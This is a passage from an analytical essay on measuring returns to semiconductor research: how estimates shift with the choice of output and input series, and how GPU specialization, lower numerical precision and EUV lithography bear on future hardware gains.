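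There is therefore good evidence that r declined on this measure, but weaker evidence that it declined gradually. Jones calls the calculation "a bit crude" because he used yearly figures without smoothing them. The performance of the leading processor rises very unevenly from year to year. In the early 2000s part of the textbook chart, for example, neighbouring processors score 6,681, 7,108 and 11,865, gains of 6% and then 67%. At constant spending, the first gain would imply a cost per doubling about eight times that implied by the second.

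Noise on that scale could easily hide a break. Jones's trend lines for performance rise 52% a year until 2003 and 23% after, which implies that the research needed for each doubling should have suddenly doubled in 2003. A steady rise of 18% a year produces the same increase in about four years. The two are hard to tell apart in unsmoothed data, so the lack of a visible jump around 2005 doesn't rule one out.

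The calculation also uses only one measure of performance, and other measures slowed at a different pace. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) cites US government figures in which performance per dollar grew 48% a year in 2000–2004 and less than 10% a year after 2008, a much more abrupt change than Jones found.

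## How the choice of data changes the answer

Transistor counts kept rising after 2004 while growth in processor speed slowed, so estimated returns to research can fall on one measure of output and rise on another. The estimate also depends on whose research an analyst counts and how they adjust spending for rising prices or salaries.

Output measures are easiest to compare against a single input series. In Davidson's series, cumulative input grew 8.5% a year before 2008 and 5.4% a year after. If an output measure grew at the same rate in both periods, its r rose by 57%. For r to stay constant, output growth had to slow by more than a third.

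### Transistor counts

Bloom and colleagues assumed that transistor counts grew at a steady 35% a year. With Davidson's input series, that assumption gives an r of 4.1 before 2008 and 6.5 after. The increase comes entirely from slower growth in research input. If the growth of transistor counts had also slowed, to 22% a year after 2008, r would have stayed constant.

*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel et al., 2021) objects that the result depends on what counts as an idea. If each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. But if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because chips were gaining transistors over a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971.

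This objection is much weaker against r. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, beta is 1 in the law of motion. If lambda is also 1, then r is 1, and transistor counts should have grown only in proportion to cumulative research. They grew about three-million-fold while research grew roughly twentyfold. As long as theta is constant, the data are enough to tell the two kinds of idea apart, and they clearly support an r well above 1.

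### Transistor density

Bloom and colleagues use the number of transistors on a whole chip, which they describe as chip density but which also rises when chips get bigger. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, separated density from chip size. They took the densest product of each year from 1959 to 2013, first from Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chipmaker, and later from Intel.

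From the early 1970s, the number of transistors per chip doubled every 25 months, transistor density every 33 months, and chip area every 8.3 years. These are continuous growth rates of 33%, 25% and 8% a year, so about a quarter of the growth in transistor counts came from larger chips. Over 1971–2014, using density instead of counts lowers r from about 5 to 3.8.

If density grew 25% a year throughout, r on this measure rose from 3.0 before 2008 to 4.7 after. But Burg and Ausubel found that steady exponential growth fits the record poorly. For example, every observation since 1999 lies above the fitted line, which shouldn't happen if the errors are random.

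One study found that S-curves, in which growth is fast at first and then slows towards a ceiling, fit better than an exponential model that allows one change of growth rate in the early 1970s. It compared the models using an information criterion, a score that is lower for a closer fit and higher for extra parameters, so lower is better. The exponential model scored −26, two successive S-curves scored −40 and six scored −46.

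The two-curve model gives a very different history of r. Its second curve reaches half its ceiling in 2008, so density could at most double after that. The fitted values imply growth of roughly 30% a year from 1973 to 2008 and 12% a year from 2008 to 2013. Combined with Davidson's input series, these growth rates imply that r fell from about 3.5 to 2.2.

In the same model, density grows about 38% a year between 2000 and 2008, with research already slowing. If cumulative input grew 6% a year over that period, r was above 6. A density-based r may therefore have risen after 2000 and fallen after 2008, so an analyst who looked at only one of these periods would misjudge the trend.

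Estimates from short periods look even less reliable under the six-curve model. In each wave, density rises at least tenfold within about six years and then barely grows for at least three. A tenfold rise averages 38% a year over six years, but 26% over nine. With input growing 5.4% a year, r would be 7.1 during the rise, close to zero on the plateau, and 4.7 over the whole wave.

It's not clear that the waves are real. Fitting six curves takes 18 parameters, and there are at most 55 yearly observations. The observations after the 1960s come mostly from Intel, so a plateau might reflect the company's choice of products rather than the state of the technology. The slow growth after 2008 could also be a pause, and Burg and Ausubel expected another wave. Intel stopped publishing transistor counts and chip sizes in 2014, although unofficial estimates for the following years showed no clear change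 in the trend.

Even a perfect density series would leave out the faster switching that smaller transistors provided under Dennard scaling, so an r based on density can't reflect the loss of that benefit.

### Processor prices

FLOP/$ does capture faster switching, but it also depends on prices, and economists disagree about how quickly processor prices fell after the mid-2000s.

The disagreement is partly about method. Official price indexes have typically been matched-model indexes, which track the price of the same chip from one period to the next. Suppose a $300 chip stays at $300 for a year, and its maker then introduces another $300 chip that is 30% faster. The old chip's price hasn't changed and the new chip has no earlier price, so the index records no change, even though buyers can get 30% more performance per dollar. A hedonic index avoids this problem by estimating how price depends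 on features such as speed and the number of cores. In this example it would record a 23% fall in price.

Some economists argue that the official figures missed continuing price declines because Intel largely stopped cutting the prices of its existing chips in the mid-2000s. Before then, those price cuts had let a matched-model index capture most of the improvement.

But the slowdown remains when better methods are used. A hedonic index of Intel's desktop processors, built from list prices, retail transaction prices and detailed chip characteristics, shows price declines slowing markedly from the late 2000s. Prices for memory chips and for the custom chips that contract manufacturers produce show the same slowdown. The contrary evidence mainly concerns Intel's processors, so Intel's pricing can't account for a slowdown across the whole industry.

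The size of the slowdown still matters for r. For r to stay at 7.1 after 2008, the price of a given amount of computing would have had to fall 32% a year. Davidson's FLOP/$ figures imply that it fell 21% a year. A hedonic index that fell 32% a year would be evidence for a constant r only if it measured performance correctly. For instance, an index that counts every additional core in full would overstate the improvement for programs that can't use them all.

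The flaw in matched-model indexes doesn't affect Davidson's estimates, because they use comparisons of what different chips deliver per dollar. It matters more for total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour, capital and materials does not explain. Statisticians calculate output by dividing an industry's revenue by a price index, so an index that misses price declines makes productivity growth look too slow.

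Bloom and colleagues used total factor productivity in the US semiconductor industry as a second measure of output. They compared smoothed productivity growth with research spending five years earlier, to allow time for the research to reach products. Research productivity by this measure fell between 5-fold and 13-fold from 1975 to 2011, depending on which research they included.

*Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) reports estimates of beta of about 0.3 on this measure, which corresponds to an r of roughly 3 to 4. These are averages for the whole period, so they can't show whether r changed. Splitting the period at 2005 would be risky, because a price index that became less accurate in the mid-2000s would produce a false decline in r at that point.

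### Charts covering a century

Some popular charts plot computing power per dollar since about 1900, from mechanical calculators to modern chips. The points lie close to a smooth line on a logarithmic scale, with no obvious slowdown after 2005, and people sometimes cite this as evidence that nothing changed.

However, a large slowdown would be hard to see on such a chart. In Davidson's data, FLOP/$ rose by about 11 orders of magnitude between 1970 and 2018. If it had kept growing at 61% a year after 2008, it would have risen by 12.7 orders of magnitude and ended 45 times higher. On a chart of 1970 to 2018 that was 20 centimetres tall, the 2018 point would be about 2.6 centimetres below the old trend. On a chart that began in 1900, the gap would be smaller still, and differences between the machines plotted could easily hide it.

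The charts also switch from one kind of machine to another, most recently from general-purpose processors to graphics processors. Switching can keep the line straight even if progress on each kind of machine is slowing.

If FLOP/$ had kept growing at 61% a year after 2008 while cumulative input grew at 5.4%, r would have risen to about 11. That steady growth would mean that returns to research had improved a great deal rather than stayed constant.

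### Which research to count

The choice of firms greatly affects the level of r. Bloom and colleagues' narrow measure multiplies each firm's research spending by the share of its patents that are in semiconductors. Their broad measure includes all the research of specialised chip firms and uses patent shares only for conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba. Some versions also halve the weight of conglomerates and of newer firms that make memory or chips for televisions and cars.

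The table gives the r that each measure implies if transistor counts grew 35% a year.

| Research counted | Rise in effective researchers, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Narrow, with some firms at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| Broad, with some firms at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

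Research productivity fell at least 8-fold on all of these measures, so the finding that ideas got harder to find holds whichever one is used. But the value of r ranges from 2.6 to 7.3 for the same output, depending on the measure.

The Intel figure is the least useful. Intel was a new company in 1971 and accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research spending. Its growth since then reflects both its rising share of the industry and the growth of research overall. It also benefited from research that other firms had already done.

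The narrow measure leaves out most of Intel's later research, because the semiconductor share of Intel's patents fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. That might be reasonable for transistor density, which depends mainly on manufacturing. But FLOP/$ also depends on processor design, and much design work falls outside the semiconductor patent class.

Davidson paired the narrow measure, including equipment makers, with FLOP/$, so his input series probably grows too slowly. In the table, the baseline grows two percentage points a year faster than the narrow measure. Adding two points to Davidson's input growth in both periods would lower r from 7.1 to about 5.8 before 2008 and from 4.3 to about 3.1 after. The fall in r between the two periods would then be 47%, instead of the 40% in his own estimates.

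The blog Nintil reworked the same spreadsheets to see whether Intel was responsible for the apparent decline in research productivity. Intel's research spending rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, before adjusting for inflation, while that of its rival AMD rose 2.4-fold. Yet AMD's processors improved about sixfold on a test of single-program speed between 2016 and 2020, while Intel's improved only 1.5-fold. On this comparison, Intel had become worse at research, so the apparent decline could have happened without ideas becoming harder to find.

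But AMD started from well behind and could learn from what Intel had already done, as Nintil acknowledges. AMD's budget, like NVIDIA's, also leaves out research by TSMC, which makes both companies' chips. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about returns at the frontier, which r is meant to measure.

A more useful calculation in the same post counts only TSMC and the equipment makers, the firms most directly responsible for fitting more transistors into the same area. Their effective number of researchers rose 8.1-fold from 1995 to 2015, or 10.5% a year. With transistor counts growing 35% a year, r is only 3.3.

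TSMC's research spending grew much faster than that of the industry as a whole, which is a reason to doubt that research on manufacturing slowed after 2000. But part of that growth came from chip companies handing production over to TSMC. When a company closes its own factories and TSMC takes on the work, TSMC's research spending can rise without any increase in total spending.

Company accounts also leave out research at universities and government laboratories. Bloom and colleagues point out that ideas from other fields would raise measured research productivity, which makes the decline they found more striking. The effect on r depends on when outside research contributed. If it contributed less after 2005 than before, measured r would fall even if returns to all relevant research were constant.

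### Salaries, prices and the stock before 1970

Graduate salaries have risen faster than prices in recent decades, by about one percentage point a year, so research effort grows that much more slowly when spending is adjusted for salaries. Between 1995 and 2015, average graduate pay rose 92% while prices rose 55.5%, according to the figures that Nintil uses. Spending by TSMC and the equipment makers rose 15.6-fold, which is 8.1-fold after adjusting for salaries and about tenfold after adjusting for prices. (The post gives 8.3-fold for prices, but that does not match its own inflation figure.)

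If Davidson's input series also grew one percentage point a year slower when adjusted for salaries, r would be 8.1 before 2008 and 5.2 after, still a fall of 36%. The fall would disappear, with the earlier estimate still at 7.1, only if graduate pay had risen no faster than prices before 2008 and 2.2 points a year faster afterwards, about twice the average gap over 1995–2015.

Graduate pay is an imperfect index. As more people go to university, the average graduate may become less able, so average graduate pay would rise more slowly than pay for a fixed level of ability. Bloom and colleagues tested this by adding one percentage point to annual salary growth, which lowered the growth of research effort from 6.8% to 5.8% a year and raised r from 5.1 to 6.0. Using GDP per person instead of salaries lowered the growth of research effort to 5.6% and raised r to 6.3. Beta rounds to 0.2 in all three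 cases.

The assumed stock of research before 1970 matters more for the comparison between periods. Suppose research effort always grew 6.7% a year and output 35%, so the true r was 5.2 throughout. An analyst who assumed half the true stock in 1971 would estimate that r rose from 4.1 before 2005 to 5.0 in 2005–2014, while one who assumed twice the true stock would estimate that it fell from 7.0 to 5.6.

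Too large an initial stock could therefore produce a false decline in returns, but Davidson's estimates show no sign of this error. In the example, doubling the initial stock makes the growth rate of cumulative input rise over time, from 5.0% to 6.2% a year, whereas in Davidson's series the growth rate falls.

Bloom and colleagues worried more about undercounting early research, so they included firms such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor, which were important in 1971 but have since disappeared or become less prominent.

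### The quality of researchers

A dollar of research may also buy less talent than it used to. Guzey and colleagues include this among four adjustments that together turn the 18-fold rise in researchers into a fall by half:

- Counting only semiconductor research reduces the rise from 18-fold to 8-fold. This is Bloom and colleagues' own narrow measure.
- If half of the remaining research now concerns other uses of semiconductors, such as solar cells and sensors, the rise is only 4-fold.
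- If the typical researcher has slipped from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability, and so produces a quarter as many ideas, there is no rise at all.
- If older and more bureaucratic companies make it twice as hard to put ideas into production, the effective number of researchers has halved.

The first two adjustments alone would raise r from about 5 to 11. Adding the third would eliminate the remaining growth in research effort, which is the denominator of r.

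The fourth doesn't belong in a measure of input. If bureaucracy makes the same researchers less productive, the returns to research have fallen, and removing those researchers from the count would hide the decline that r should measure.

The talent adjustment is more reasonable in principle, but the evidence for its size is thin. It comes from studies that followed mathematically gifted young people in the United States. Those in the top 0.25% of ability were 6 to 18 times as likely as those just inside the top 1% to reach milestones such as a patent or a science doctorate. These studies don't show how the ability of semiconductor researchers changed or how many ideas each produced.

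Bloom and colleagues use pay to adjust for talent, but Guzey and colleagues object that pay varies far less than ability. Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 22% more than the average male graduate. If someone like him left for another industry, research spending would barely reflect the loss. One exceptional engineer is weak evidence, but salaries probably do understate differences in ability.

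Bloom and colleagues respond in an appendix to the essay by Guzey and colleagues, asking whether anyone really believes that the world had as many researchers of constant quality working on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005. Guzey and colleagues don't believe it either and present the four adjustments only as a robustness test. The response is convincing about the direction of the trend, but it doesn't establish the value of r. If research effort grew 3.4% a year instead of 6.7%, ideas would still have become harder to find, but r would be twice as high.

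Falling talent could also explain part of the apparent decline in r. In a rough reconstruction of Davidson's series, the growth of yearly spending slows from 10% in 1970 to 4% in 2000 and then stays there. Without an adjustment for talent, r is about 42% lower after 2008 than before. If the quality of research per dollar declines steadily from 1971, at a rate that makes it fourfold lower by 2014, r is about 10 before 2008 and 8 after, a fall of 22%. The fall is smaller because the same yearly loss of quality cancels a larger share of input growth when spending is growing slowly.

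For r to stay at 7.1 rather than fall at all, a dollar of research in 2008–2018 would have to count for about half as much as a dollar before 2008. The growth of software companies could have drawn talent away from chips in those years, but a sudden halving seems too large for that to explain.

Some broader evidence suggests that returns to research have risen. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) used census data on US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and found that productivity had become sharply more responsive to research spending. But their result covers manufacturing as a whole, and chips could easily be an exception.

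### The direction of change for each pairing

The final table combines the main inputs and outputs and shows which way r moved after about 2005. The first column uses Davidson's periods, before and after 2008, where the output data allow. The S-curve figures end in 2013, and the processor speed figures compare 1986–2003 with 2008–2018.

Each of the other columns makes one change to the input. The salary and broader-coverage columns use the adjustments of one and two percentage points a year, and the talent column uses the steady decline in quality. The column for TSMC and the equipment makers is based on the assumption that their research grew steadily at its 1995–2015 average rate, because the published figures cover only 1995 and 2015.

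Whether r rises or falls depends far more on the choice of output than on the choice of input. It rises only for the two outputs assumed to grow at a constant rate, and falls wherever the output data allow for a slowdown after 2005. It would probably also fall if output were measured with processor price indexes, unless those indexes have missed most of the decline in prices.

| Output | Davidson's input series | Adjusted for salaries | Broader coverage of firms' research | TSMC and equipment makers only | Adjusted for declining talent |
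|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor count, growing 35% a year | Rises, 4.1 to 6.5 | Rises | Rises | Flat | Rises |
| Transistor density, growing 25% a year | Rises, 3.0 to 4.7 | Rises | Rises | Flat | Rises |
| Transistor density, following two S-curves | Falls, 3.5 to 2.2 | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| FLOP/$ | Falls, 7.1 to 4.3 | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls, but by less |
| Processor speed | Falls, 4.9 to 2.5 | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |

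## Gains from graphics processors and specialized chips

When power limits how much of a chip can run at once, designers can still get more computation from each joule by building chips that do fewer kinds of work. Graphics processors were originally made for drawing images but also suit neural networks, and NVIDIA and its competitors have specialized them further for neural networks since the mid-2010s. Davidson's r of 5.2 comes from graphics processors, so how well it predicts future returns depends partly on whether their past gains can be repeated.

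### How specialized chips save energy and space

A general-purpose processor spends most of its energy on work other than arithmetic. To multiply two lists of numbers element by element and add up the products, it has to decode instructions, update a counter, check whether any elements remain and jump back to the start of the loop for each pair. As *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) explains, a circuit built only for this calculation can skip most of these steps, so it is faster and uses less energy.

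Nearly all the energy an ARM processor uses to perform a 16-bit addition is overhead. *Hardware for Deep Learning*, by NVIDIA's chief scientist (Dally 2023), puts the energy of the addition itself at 0.032 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The instruction that performs it takes 250 picojoules, almost 8,000 times as much.

A graphics processor has thousands of simple arithmetic units instead of a few complex cores. One instruction controls a group of units, which apply it to different data, so each calculation needs less control circuitry. This works only for tasks made up of many identical operations.

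Tensor cores, NVIDIA's matrix units, go further by doing more arithmetic per instruction. On NVIDIA's chips, fetching and decoding an instruction and loading its data takes about 30 picojoules, 20 times the 1.5 picojoules used by a single 16-bit multiply-and-add. A matrix instruction has the same overhead, but its arithmetic uses 110 picojoules. If it covers 64 multiply-adds, as in the first tensor cores, it takes 140 picojoules in total, compared with about 2,000 for 64 separate instructions.

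Moving data also uses a lot of energy. Reading a 32-bit number from off-chip memory takes 640 picojoules, compared with 5 picojoules from a small on-chip memory. Specialized chips save energy by keeping data close to the arithmetic units and using it several times before fetching more.

Lower precision saves energy and space. Neural networks can often tolerate rounding errors that would spoil a scientific simulation, so designers can store each number in fewer bits. This also makes the multipliers smaller, as Dally's figures for a 45-nanometre process show.

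| Multiplication | Energy (picojoules) | Circuit area (square micrometres) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating-point | 3.7 | 7,700 |
| 16-bit floating-point | 1.1 | 1,640 |
| 8-bit integer | 0.2 | 282 |

A multiplier shrinks more than fourfold when the number of bits halves, but the data it needs only halves. On a given NVIDIA chip, halving the bits usually doubles the speed of the tensor cores, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*

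### Price-performance trends

In an early Epoch AI study of 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, 32-bit operations per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. That is a continuous growth rate of 28% a year, the same as in Davidson's graphics processor row.

Two newer datasets include specialized features that the early study mostly leaves out. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* covers 102 chips released from 2007 to 2025. Epoch AI's latest figures cover 24 AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, including Google's and Amazon's, and give more weight to chips that buyers spent more on. The last column below shows each growth rate divided by Davidson's 5.4% for cumulative research input.

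| Chips | Computation | Doubling time per dollar (years) | Continuous growth rate | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 470 graphics processors, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 2.46 | 28% | 5.2 |
| The 26 of these common in machine learning | 32-bit | 2.07 | 33% | 6.2 |
| The 57 best of these when released | 32-bit | 2.95 | 23% | 4.4 |
| NVIDIA datacentre processors, 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 2.5 | 27% | 5.0 |
| NVIDIA datacentre processors, 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 2.0 | 34% | 6.3 |
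| AI chips, 2023–2025 | Operations multiplied by bits | 1.7 | 40% | 7.4 |

In the early study, prices of machine-learning chips seem to have improved faster than average, but this is weak evidence. The difference isn't statistically significant, and Epoch AI suggests it may only reflect laboratories starting to buy better chips.

The NVIDIA growth rates are probably a little low because they use prices that are not adjusted for inflation. They are also uncertain because NVIDIA does not usually publish prices for its best datacentre chips, and the per-dollar trends omit about a third of the chips for lack of a price.

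The r of 7.4 is the least reliable estimate. Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's new Blackwell chips. A three-year trend that depends heavily on one product generation is weak evidence about the long run. Statistical uncertainty in the growth rate alone gives a range for r of 5.7 to 9.4. Davidson's input figure also ends before this period starts.

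### Gains at fixed precision

Lower precision explains some of the higher values, but not Davidson's 5.2, because the matching trend counts only 32-bit operations. The 16-bit series for NVIDIA uses 32-bit performance for chips before 2016, when the company added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic. That change and the first tensor cores a year later together raised performance about tenfold. Spread over 18 years, that increase adds 13 percentage points to annual growth. Without it, r would be about 4.0 instead of 6.3.

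Even the 32-bit series for NVIDIA doesn't hold precision constant, because from 2020 it includes a tensor-core format that keeps only 19 bits of each number.

These gains are easier to separate by comparing two NVIDIA chips, the P100, released in 2016, and Blackwell Ultra, released in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Blackwell Ultra costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 after adjusting for inflation. The table lists speeds in trillions of operations per second and is again based on an assumed growth rate of 5.4% a year for cumulative research.

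| Computation | P100 | Blackwell Ultra | Gain | Gain per dollar | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit without tensor cores | 11 | 80 | 7-fold | 1.3-fold | 0.6 |
| 16-bit, with tensor cores on the newer chip | 21 | 2,500 | 118-fold | 21-fold | 6.1 |
| Lowest precision in each case (16-bit, then 4-bit) | 21 | 14,000 | 660-fold | 120-fold | 9.5 |

The same nine years of research therefore give an r from 0.6 to 9.5. The lowest value understates progress in the underlying technology, because NVIDIA could have used the tensor cores' area for more ordinary 32-bit units. The highest value counts a 4-bit operation as equal to a 16-bit one. The middle row is the most useful for a forecaster interested in neural networks, but most of its gain comes from a new kind of circuit.

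Across a wider range of chips, Epoch AI credits tensor cores and low-precision formats with about half of the growth in performance since they appeared.

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has claimed much faster progress, with a thousandfold gain in AI computing from 2016 to 2024. A factor of about four comes from switching from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers. Another factor of two comes from assuming sparsity in the 2024 figure, a feature that lets the chip skip half of the multiplications if enough of the numbers are zero. Without these two changes, the gain is about 130-fold.

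Epoch AI tries to avoid the problem in its latest series by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits, so that doubling the speed by halving the bits counts as no gain. But Blackwell Ultra runs about three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, and the series appears to use its 4-bit speed. Using the 8-bit speed instead would reduce the rise in average price-performance between early 2023 and late 2025 from 2.5-fold to about 2.1-fold.

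Other capabilities of the same NVIDIA chips improved far more slowly. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can exchange data with off-chip memory, grew 7.8% a year per dollar, for an r of 1.4. On chips with few 64-bit units, 64-bit operations per dollar grew only 4.9% a year, for an r of 0.9. So scientists who need high precision have gained much less from recent chip research than AI companies have.

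### A halving of precision, worked through

Suppose r is 5 at fixed precision and cumulative research grows 5.4% a year, so price-performance grows 27% a year. Now suppose designers also halve the number of bits every four years, and each halving doubles the number of operations. This adds 17 percentage points to annual growth, raising it to 44% and the measured r to 8.2.

The halvings can't continue for long.

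| Bits per number | Distinct values | Operations relative to 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | About 4.3 billion | 1 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 2 |
| 8 | 256 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 2 | 32 |

NVIDIA's chips have already gone from 32-bit numbers to 4-bit ones. At most two halvings remain, and they may not be usable, since a 2-bit number can take only four values. Once the halvings stop, r returns to 5, because the earlier gains remain but no longer add to growth.

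An analyst who measured an r of 8.2 and assumed it would last would predict 24.6 doublings of performance per dollar over the next three doublings of cumulative research. The true figure is 15 doublings from progress at fixed precision plus at most two from lower precision, so the analyst's forecast of performance per dollar would be about 200 times too high.

Tensor cores have a similar limit. They reduced the overhead from 20 times the energy used for arithmetic to about a quarter of the arithmetic energy, so eliminating the rest would save only about a fifth of the total energy.

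### How much comes from better transistors

The gains from design would matter less for forecasts if most progress still came from transistors. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) separated the gains from design from those due to transistors. Using datasheets for about 2,600 processors, they estimated how fast each specialized chip should be, given its power limit and the number and speed of its transistors. They divided the actual gain by the expected gain and called the result the chip specialization return. If a chip is ten times as fast as an older one, and its transistors explain an eightfold gain, the return is 1.25.

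| Chips and task | Total gain | Specialization return |
|---|---|---|
| Custom chips for Bitcoin mining, per unit of area | 510-fold | 1.7 |
| Graphics processors, frame rates in games | 13- to 16-fold | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| Video decoders, speed | Up to 64-fold | Below 1 for the fastest |
| Reprogrammable chips running image-recognition networks | About 9- to 24-fold | Up to 6 |

Better transistors account for nearly all of the improvement in chips for Bitcoin mining, games and video. Switching from general-purpose processors to custom Bitcoin chips brought a huge gain, which Fuchs and Wentzlaff call a "non-recurring boost", but the return from specialization hardly improved from one custom chip to the next. Neural networks were an exception. Fuchs and Wentzlaff attributed this to the field being new and expected the return to level off there too.

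Dally's breakdown of the gains for neural networks is almost the reverse. NVIDIA's chips went from about 4 trillion operations per second in 2012 to 4,000 trillion in 2022. He attributes a factor of 16 to number formats, 12.5 to more complex instructions such as those for tensor cores, 2 to sparsity and 2.5 to better manufacturing processes. On a logarithmic scale, manufacturing accounts for 13% of the gain.

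Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Tensor cores need room for many more multipliers, which smaller transistors provide. Fuchs and Wentzlaff count the benefit of extra parallel units as a transistor gain, whereas Dally's factor for manufacturing probably leaves most of it out. His factor of 16 for number formats is also larger than the fourfold gain that halving the number of bits twice usually gives on the same chip. The tasks also differ, since games had run on graphics processors for years before the period Fuchs and Wentzlaff studied, while NVIDIA had barely begun to design for neural networks in 2012.

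*Defying Moore* estimates what newer transistors would do for an unchanged design. Going from a 12-nanometre to a 3-nanometre process would let a chip of the same size do arithmetic about 14.5 times as fast, but it would not speed up the off-chip memory. A neural network that spends 64% of its time on arithmetic and 35% waiting for data would therefore run only about 2.5 times as fast. The article's best case is 2.9 times, well short of the eightfold gain that the traditional reading of Moore's law would suggest for three process generations.

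These results suggest that better chip design is not a full substitute for better transistors. Design contributed a great deal to neural networks in the 2010s, but partly because designers found uses for additional transistors. If transistors stopped improving, some of the gains that Dally credits to design would probably stop too.

### Whether specialization can keep delivering

A series of one-time gains can produce a lasting trend. Processor performance before 2003 also relied on gains that couldn't continue indefinitely, such as those from letting chips run hotter. If designers keep finding new ideas at the same rate, r can stay high even though the gains from each idea run out. This is the best argument against subtracting the gains from tensor cores and lower precision.

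Many designs could provide the next gains. *Defying Moore* describes a simulated 12-nanometre design that outperforms NVIDIA's A100 and H100, which use 7- and 5-nanometre processes. Dally reports that a 5-nanometre test chip performed 95.6 trillion operations per joule, compared with 9 trillion for the H100.

Neither result shows that chips of this kind would be cheaper per operation. A simulation leaves out many of the problems of a commercial product. The test chip used 4-bit numbers, half of them zeros, while the H100 figure is for 8-bit numbers. The test chip also ran at its lowest voltage, which saves energy but slows it, so a buyer would need more silicon to do the same work in the same time.

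In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's H100, according to Epoch AI's data. However, Google's cost is what it pays its manufacturing partners, while the H100's price includes NVIDIA's large profit margin. Some of the difference therefore comes from removing that margin, which is another gain that can happen only once.

Changes to memory and packaging can also improve performance. When NVIDIA adopted stacked memory in 2016, bandwidth more than doubled, from 333 to 732 gigabytes per second. Its Blackwell chips join two pieces of silicon in one package because a single piece was already about as large as manufacturers can print. *Monad* (2023) points out that smaller pieces have fewer defects and let designers specialize each one, although connections between pieces are slower or use more energy than wires within a piece. The gains per dollar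 have been modest so far, because stacked memory is expensive and two pieces of silicon cost more than one.

Better software can also get more performance from the same chip. NVIDIA made its A100 up to 2.5 times as fast at training neural networks in two and a half years through software alone. These gains don't change peak FLOP/$, so they aren't part of r. Including them would require adding software research to the input.

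More flexible designs might keep specialized chips useful for longer. However, *The Configuration Wall* (2025) describes how a chip with more settings can take longer to set up for each task, and it does no useful work during setup.

Specialization will probably keep producing gains, but more slowly than in the decade after 2012. The two largest factors Dally identified, number formats and complex instructions, have little room left for improvement. His proposals include better number formats, more sparsity and memory stacked on the chip. Any of these could help, but none has yet produced a gain per dollar like that of tensor cores. Some caution is needed here, because Fuchs and Wentzlaff's forecasts assumed that transistors would stop improving at 5 nanometres, which was too pessimistic.

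### Whose research produced the gains

Like Davidson's 5.2, every r calculated above from graphics processors or AI chips divides the progress of one class of chip by research on all semiconductors. Research on manufacturing benefits almost every chip, but design research is more specific, so the split between transistors and design suggests a correction. Take the 28% annual growth behind Davidson's estimate, and let s be the share that comes from design. Suppose the industry's cumulative research, growing 5.4% a year, produced the transistor gains, while NVIDIA's research, growing 14% a year, produced the design gains. The number of doublings in performance when both research totals double is then

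r = (1 - s) × 28/5.4 + s × 28/14

If transistors explain all of the gains, r is 5.2. Fuchs and Wentzlaff's results for games imply that design accounts for at most 17% of the gains, which lowers r to 4.6. If design accounts for half of the gains, r is 3.6, and if it accounts for all of them, r is 2.0. This correction is rough because NVIDIA also borrowed ideas from earlier parallel computers and from its competitors. But the correction can only lower the estimate of r as long as research on graphics processors grew faster than research on chips in general.

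The mismatch has probably worsened since 2022. In Epoch AI's data, spending on AI chips rose 16-fold, from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. These figures measure sales, not research, but such growth gives companies strong reasons to move engineers towards AI chips. If cumulative research on AI chips grew 20% a year over that period, the r of 7.4 in the trends table would fall to 2.0.

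Moving researchers from other chips to AI chips can speed up progress on AI chips without increasing the industry's total research, but only up to a point. If the share of research that benefits AI chips rises from 10% to 40%, the amount of that research quadruples. It can then grow at most another 2.5-fold, because the share can't exceed 100%.

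## Extreme ultraviolet lithography and the years since 2019

AI chips have depended on smaller transistors, and since 2019 the smallest have been made using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. EUV makes r harder to measure because companies and governments funded its development for decades before it improved any product.

### Why chipmakers needed a shorter wavelength

A lithography machine prints a chip layer by layer, projecting the pattern on a mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The narrowest line it can print in one exposure is

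line width = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics focus on the wafer. The factor k depends on the process but can't fall below 0.25 for closely spaced lines.

Before EUV, the most advanced machines used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. In 2007 ASML, the Dutch company that is now the only maker of EUV machines, reached a numerical aperture of 1.35 by projecting the light through a layer of water. For these values, the formula gives a limit of about 36 nanometres.

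Chipmakers got below that limit by dividing a layer's pattern between two or more masks and printing them one after another. Each extra exposure has to line up almost perfectly with the one before and adds processing steps, so the layer takes longer to make and costs more, and more chips fail.

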